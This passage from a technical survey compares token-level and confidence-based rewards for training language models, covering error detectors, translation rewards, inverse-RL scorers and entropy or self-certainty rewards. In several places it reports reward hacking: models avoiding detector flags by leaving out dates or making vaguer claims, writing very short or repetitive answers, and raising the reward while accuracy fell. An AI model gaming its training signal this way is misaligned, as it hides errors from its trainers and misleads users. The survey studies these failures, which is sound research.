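Even a detector whose flags are mostly false alarms is far more selective than a penalty for the whole answer. But the table covers only one answer, and training uses many. Suppose the model writes 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a harmless phrase appears in 40 of each. If each right answer earns +1 and each wrong answer earns −1, the rewards for that phrase cancel out. A detector that wrongly flags the phrase one time in ten penalizes it eight times, with nothing to offset the penalties. More samples reduce the noise in whole-answer rewards, but they don't remove a detector's consistent mistakes.

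The example also treats each token as independent. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then adds 10 to get 64, the detector might flag both lines or only the first. Flagging the second could teach the model that 54 + 10 is not 64. But if the first error led the model to write 300 useless tokens, the token that caused them should get a larger penalty than a single flag gives. The standard policy gradient handles this by including later rewards in each token's advantage. This makes the advantage less local, so a false alarm late in the answer also affects the tokens before it.

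Finally, the detector's precision and recall change as the model learns. Suppose the detector catches 90% of one kind of error and 30% of another, and the answer has four of each. On average it catches 3.6 of the first kind and 1.2 of the second, so its recall is 0.6. If training removes three of the easily caught errors and none of the others, the detector catches 2.1 of the remaining five. Recall falls to 0.42 and, if the 7.2 false alarms remain, precision falls to 0.23. Both fall because most of the easily caught errors are gone, even though the detector still catches the same percentage of each kind.

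The model can also avoid flags without making fewer mistakes, for example by leaving out dates or making vaguer claims. A missing token can't receive a penalty, just as a deleted word can't receive a confidence score. In Ragni and colleagues' study, a recogniser trained on confident transcripts learned to leave words out, although it wasn't trained to raise its confidence.

### Word-level rewards in translation

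Machine translation offers a direct test of token-level rewards. Its methods for estimating the quality of single words are closely related to word confidence in speech recognition. Ueffing and colleagues adapted word posteriors to translation, and *Confidence estimation for NLP applications* (Gandrabur, Foster and Lapalme, 2006) presented confidence estimation as one general approach for both fields.

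Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, based rewards on xCOMET, a neural model that marks translation errors as minor, major or critical. They gave each token a reward of 8 if it was correct, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. For comparison, they also combined the same error marks into one reward per sentence. The table gives scores from COMET22, an automatic measure of translation quality where higher is better. NLLB is a translation model, while Tower and Gemma are language models. All three had already been trained on human translations.

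| Model and test set | Before rewards | Sentence reward | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–German (2018) | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, English–French | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French–English | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| Tower, English–German (2024) | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| Gemma, English–German (2024) | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Token rewards scored higher on COMET22 in every row, by 0.15 to 2.25 points. However, COMET22 belongs to the same family of measures as the reward, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce text that such measures score highly. On the two French test sets, chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a human translation, fell by 6 to 8 points. BLEU, a similar count for words, rose slightly, so the drop in chrF is hard to interpret.

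Human judgements are better evidence than automatic measures. Two professional translators rated 200 of NLLB's German translations from the 2018 set on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations by the model trained with token rewards averaged 66.9 from one translator and 56.1 from the other, compared with 66.8 and 57.6 for sentence rewards. The automatic measure had shown a gain of more than a point here, but the translators' ratings did not. On Tower's translations of the 2024 set, token rewards averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than sentence rewards. The advantage was larger for long inputs, where a single reward gives the least information about which words were wrong.

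The reward values assigned to errors mattered as much as the errors' location. On English–French, Ramos and colleagues also tried rewards of 0, −1, −5 and −25, the standard weights for human evaluation. This gave a COMET22 score of 85.97, slightly lower than before reinforcement learning. Rewarding a correct token with +1 and any error with −1 gave 85.87. They conclude that gradual differences between rewards make training more stable. Their successful scale gives even a critical error a positive reward, so a longer translation can collect more reward just by having more tokens. They report that PPO, the training algorithm they used, helps to limit this by restricting the size of each update.

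### Dense rewards learned from expert solutions

A scorer can find errors well and still be a poor reward. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a scorer without any marked errors. Its positive examples were expert solutions and the model's own solutions that reached the expert's answer. Its negative examples were solutions with a different answer and expert solutions that the researchers had corrupted. For each token, the scorer estimates the probability $D_t$ that it comes from a positive example, and the reward is

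$$r_t = \ln\frac{D_t}{1-D_t}$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.2, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.1 gives −2.2. The scorer learned from every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last token.

To test how well the reward locates errors, Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) and changed one number or operator in each. They predicted that the error was at the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. The first two columns show how often this prediction was within one token of the change, and how often it would be by chance. The other columns show the accuracy of models trained directly on expert solutions or with each version of the reward.

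| Model | Error located | Chance | Expert solutions | Reward at last token | Every 15th | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 11.4% | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 12.1% | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.0% | 11.7% | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

The paper's headline localisation rate of 86.1% comes from the scorer with a reward at every fifteenth token. It counts any location within seven tokens of the error as correct, a test on which chance would reach 56%. The errors were artificial, with exactly one in each solution.

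The every-token reward located errors far better than chance but was rarely the best for training. Across three models and three subjects, the last-token reward did best in seven of nine cases. The every-token reward did best in one case, by 0.1 points, and worst of the three rewards in four. Fanconi and colleagues explain that scoring every token amplifies the scorer's mistakes. In some runs, the reward kept rising but accuracy did not.

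The labels are one likely source of those mistakes. If only the last line of a solution is wrong, the scorer also learns to give low scores to the correct lines before it. The score at the last token should be more reliable because it is based on the whole solution.

However, Fanconi and colleagues averaged the token rewards and gave every token in the solution the same advantage, so training did not single out the tokens that the scorer had marked down. The poor results show that averaging many unreliable scores can produce a bad reward, but the experiment did not test whether token-level advantages would have worked better.

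The same scores were more useful for selection. When the researchers generated 16 solutions with the Qwen2.5 model whose accuracy had dropped to 38.4% and picked the one with the highest average reward, accuracy was 55.7%. Choosing by reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 tests. During selection, the scorer only ranks a fixed set of solutions, and the model doesn't adapt to the scorer's mistakes.

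Every method in the table, including those that beat training on expert solutions, may have made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B worse. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, measured 90.6% on GSM8K for this model before any further training, though their prompts and sampling may differ from those used for the table.

### A model's own confidence as the reward

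Prabhudesai and colleagues used a reward that needs no scorer at all. They took the entropy at each token, averaged it over the answer and rewarded low values. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty, which measures how far the model's distribution is from one that gives all tokens the same probability:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\ln\big(|V|\,p_v\big)$$

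$V$ is the vocabulary and $|V|$ is its size. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so very unlikely tokens affect it strongly. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08. Changing the last three to 0.028, 0.001 and 0.001 raises it to 2.97, although the top token's probability is still 0.97. The entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.14.

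Both methods compute a signal at every token, then average it over the answer. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and an answer's advantage depends on how its average compares with the others. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so neither method shows where the answer went wrong.

Early results from using a local score as the reward were good. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on 7,500 competition problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the model was trained with the correct answers. On new programming problems, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct maths answers lowered it to 8.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It had mostly produced repetitive text before training, and much of its gain must therefore have come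 from learning to write a usable answer.

Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this by also training with a reward for correct formatting and with a random reward. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The average covers five benchmarks, including the two shown.

| Reward | GSM8K | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.6% | 11.0% | 50.2% |
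| Correct format | 91.3% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 93.3% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| Self-certainty | 92.9% | 20.0% | 55.5% |
| Low entropy | 91.1% | 27.0% | 57.7% |

Rewarding formatting, or even giving random rewards, produces about a third of the gain from rewarding low entropy. Low entropy beats the other confidence rewards only because of AIME, which has just 30 problems. Without AIME, agreement would be slightly ahead.

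*No Free Lunch* (2025) found similar early gains for base models, which have been trained only to predict text, but little improvement for models already tuned to follow instructions. All six of Prabhudesai and colleagues' models had been tuned this way, and they did improve. But the researchers usually trained them on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training problems, and there five of the six models gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The sixth, a Mistral model, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%.

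### Why the gains turn into losses

With longer training, the gains often disappear. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems with five rewards of this kind. Accuracy rose and then fell with every reward. The training settings affected when the fall began, and the most stable ones delayed it to about 1,000 steps.

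The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities favours short answers. Ten tokens at 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while a hundred tokens at 0.99 have a product of only 0.37, so the model learned to write very little. Rewarding low average entropy favours long, repetitive answers. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens with almost no entropy roughly halves the average. Models trained with this reward began to repeat themselves. Models trained on self-certainty or agreement declined more slowly.

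*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. In runs with two small models, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero.

Supporters and critics of these rewards largely agree on why they work at first. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), which reports large gains from training on a single unlabelled example, attributes them to making better use of what the model already knows. He and colleagues call the same process sharpening and show how it works for a reward based on agreement. If training fully optimised this reward while limiting how far the model may move, the probability $p$ of the most common answer would change to

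$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the limit. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 0.40 would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds. If the correct answer started at 0.35, it would fall to 0.04. The formula doesn't contain whether an answer is correct, so training helps only on problems where the model's favourite answer is already right.

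He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward based on token probabilities. The model's main answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it became more confident in its answer, whether or not that answer was right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) accordingly gives two conditions for low entropy to be a useful reward: the model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems at hand.

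Sharpening explains why the gains stop, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. If, for each problem, the model ended up always giving the answer it originally gave most often, its accuracy would match that of a majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. For accuracy to fall below its starting point, these most common answers have to get worse during training, but the proof by He and colleagues assumes that they stay the same.

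*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained models on their own majority answers and found that the share of these answers that were correct kept falling before accuracy dropped sharply. Updates for one problem affect the answers to others, so mistakes can spread and become new training labels. Training became stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority answers. This removal acts as a perfect version of the confidence filter in speech recognition, but it requires the correct answers, which the method was supposed to do without.

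In work by He and colleagues, training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, perhaps because it changes the model less broadly. This fits Prabhudesai and colleagues' results, since most of their training sets had only 30 to 500 problems.

Lu and colleagues suspect that averaging is part of the problem. Suppose an answer has 95 tokens with a self-certainty of 20 and 5 with a self-certainty of 2. Its average is 19.1, so it scores higher than an answer with 19 at every token, despite having five very doubtful tokens. In their experiments, rewarding only the most certain tenth of the tokens produced fast gains but a large later decline. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain. Similarly, when speech researchers combined token scores into word scores, the minimum usually identified errors better than the mean.

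The paper's own method sorts each answer's tokens from most to least self-certain and compares answers at several points in this ranking. An answer wins a comparison if it is ahead at enough of these points, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same problem. With eight answers, it has to beat six of the other seven. The table shows average accuracy on 12 maths and science benchmarks.

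| Model | Before training | Average self-certainty | Lu and colleagues' method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The results for their method come from the end of training, while those for average self-certainty come from the point where it did best on validation problems. Finding that point requires correct answers, so a method that stays accurate until the end has a practical advantage. More surprisingly, their method beat training with correct answers on both Qwen models. But Qwen2.5 also improved with random rewards in Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests, so gains on Qwen models may be weak evidence of the reward's quality. The gain on Llama was only 1.5 points.
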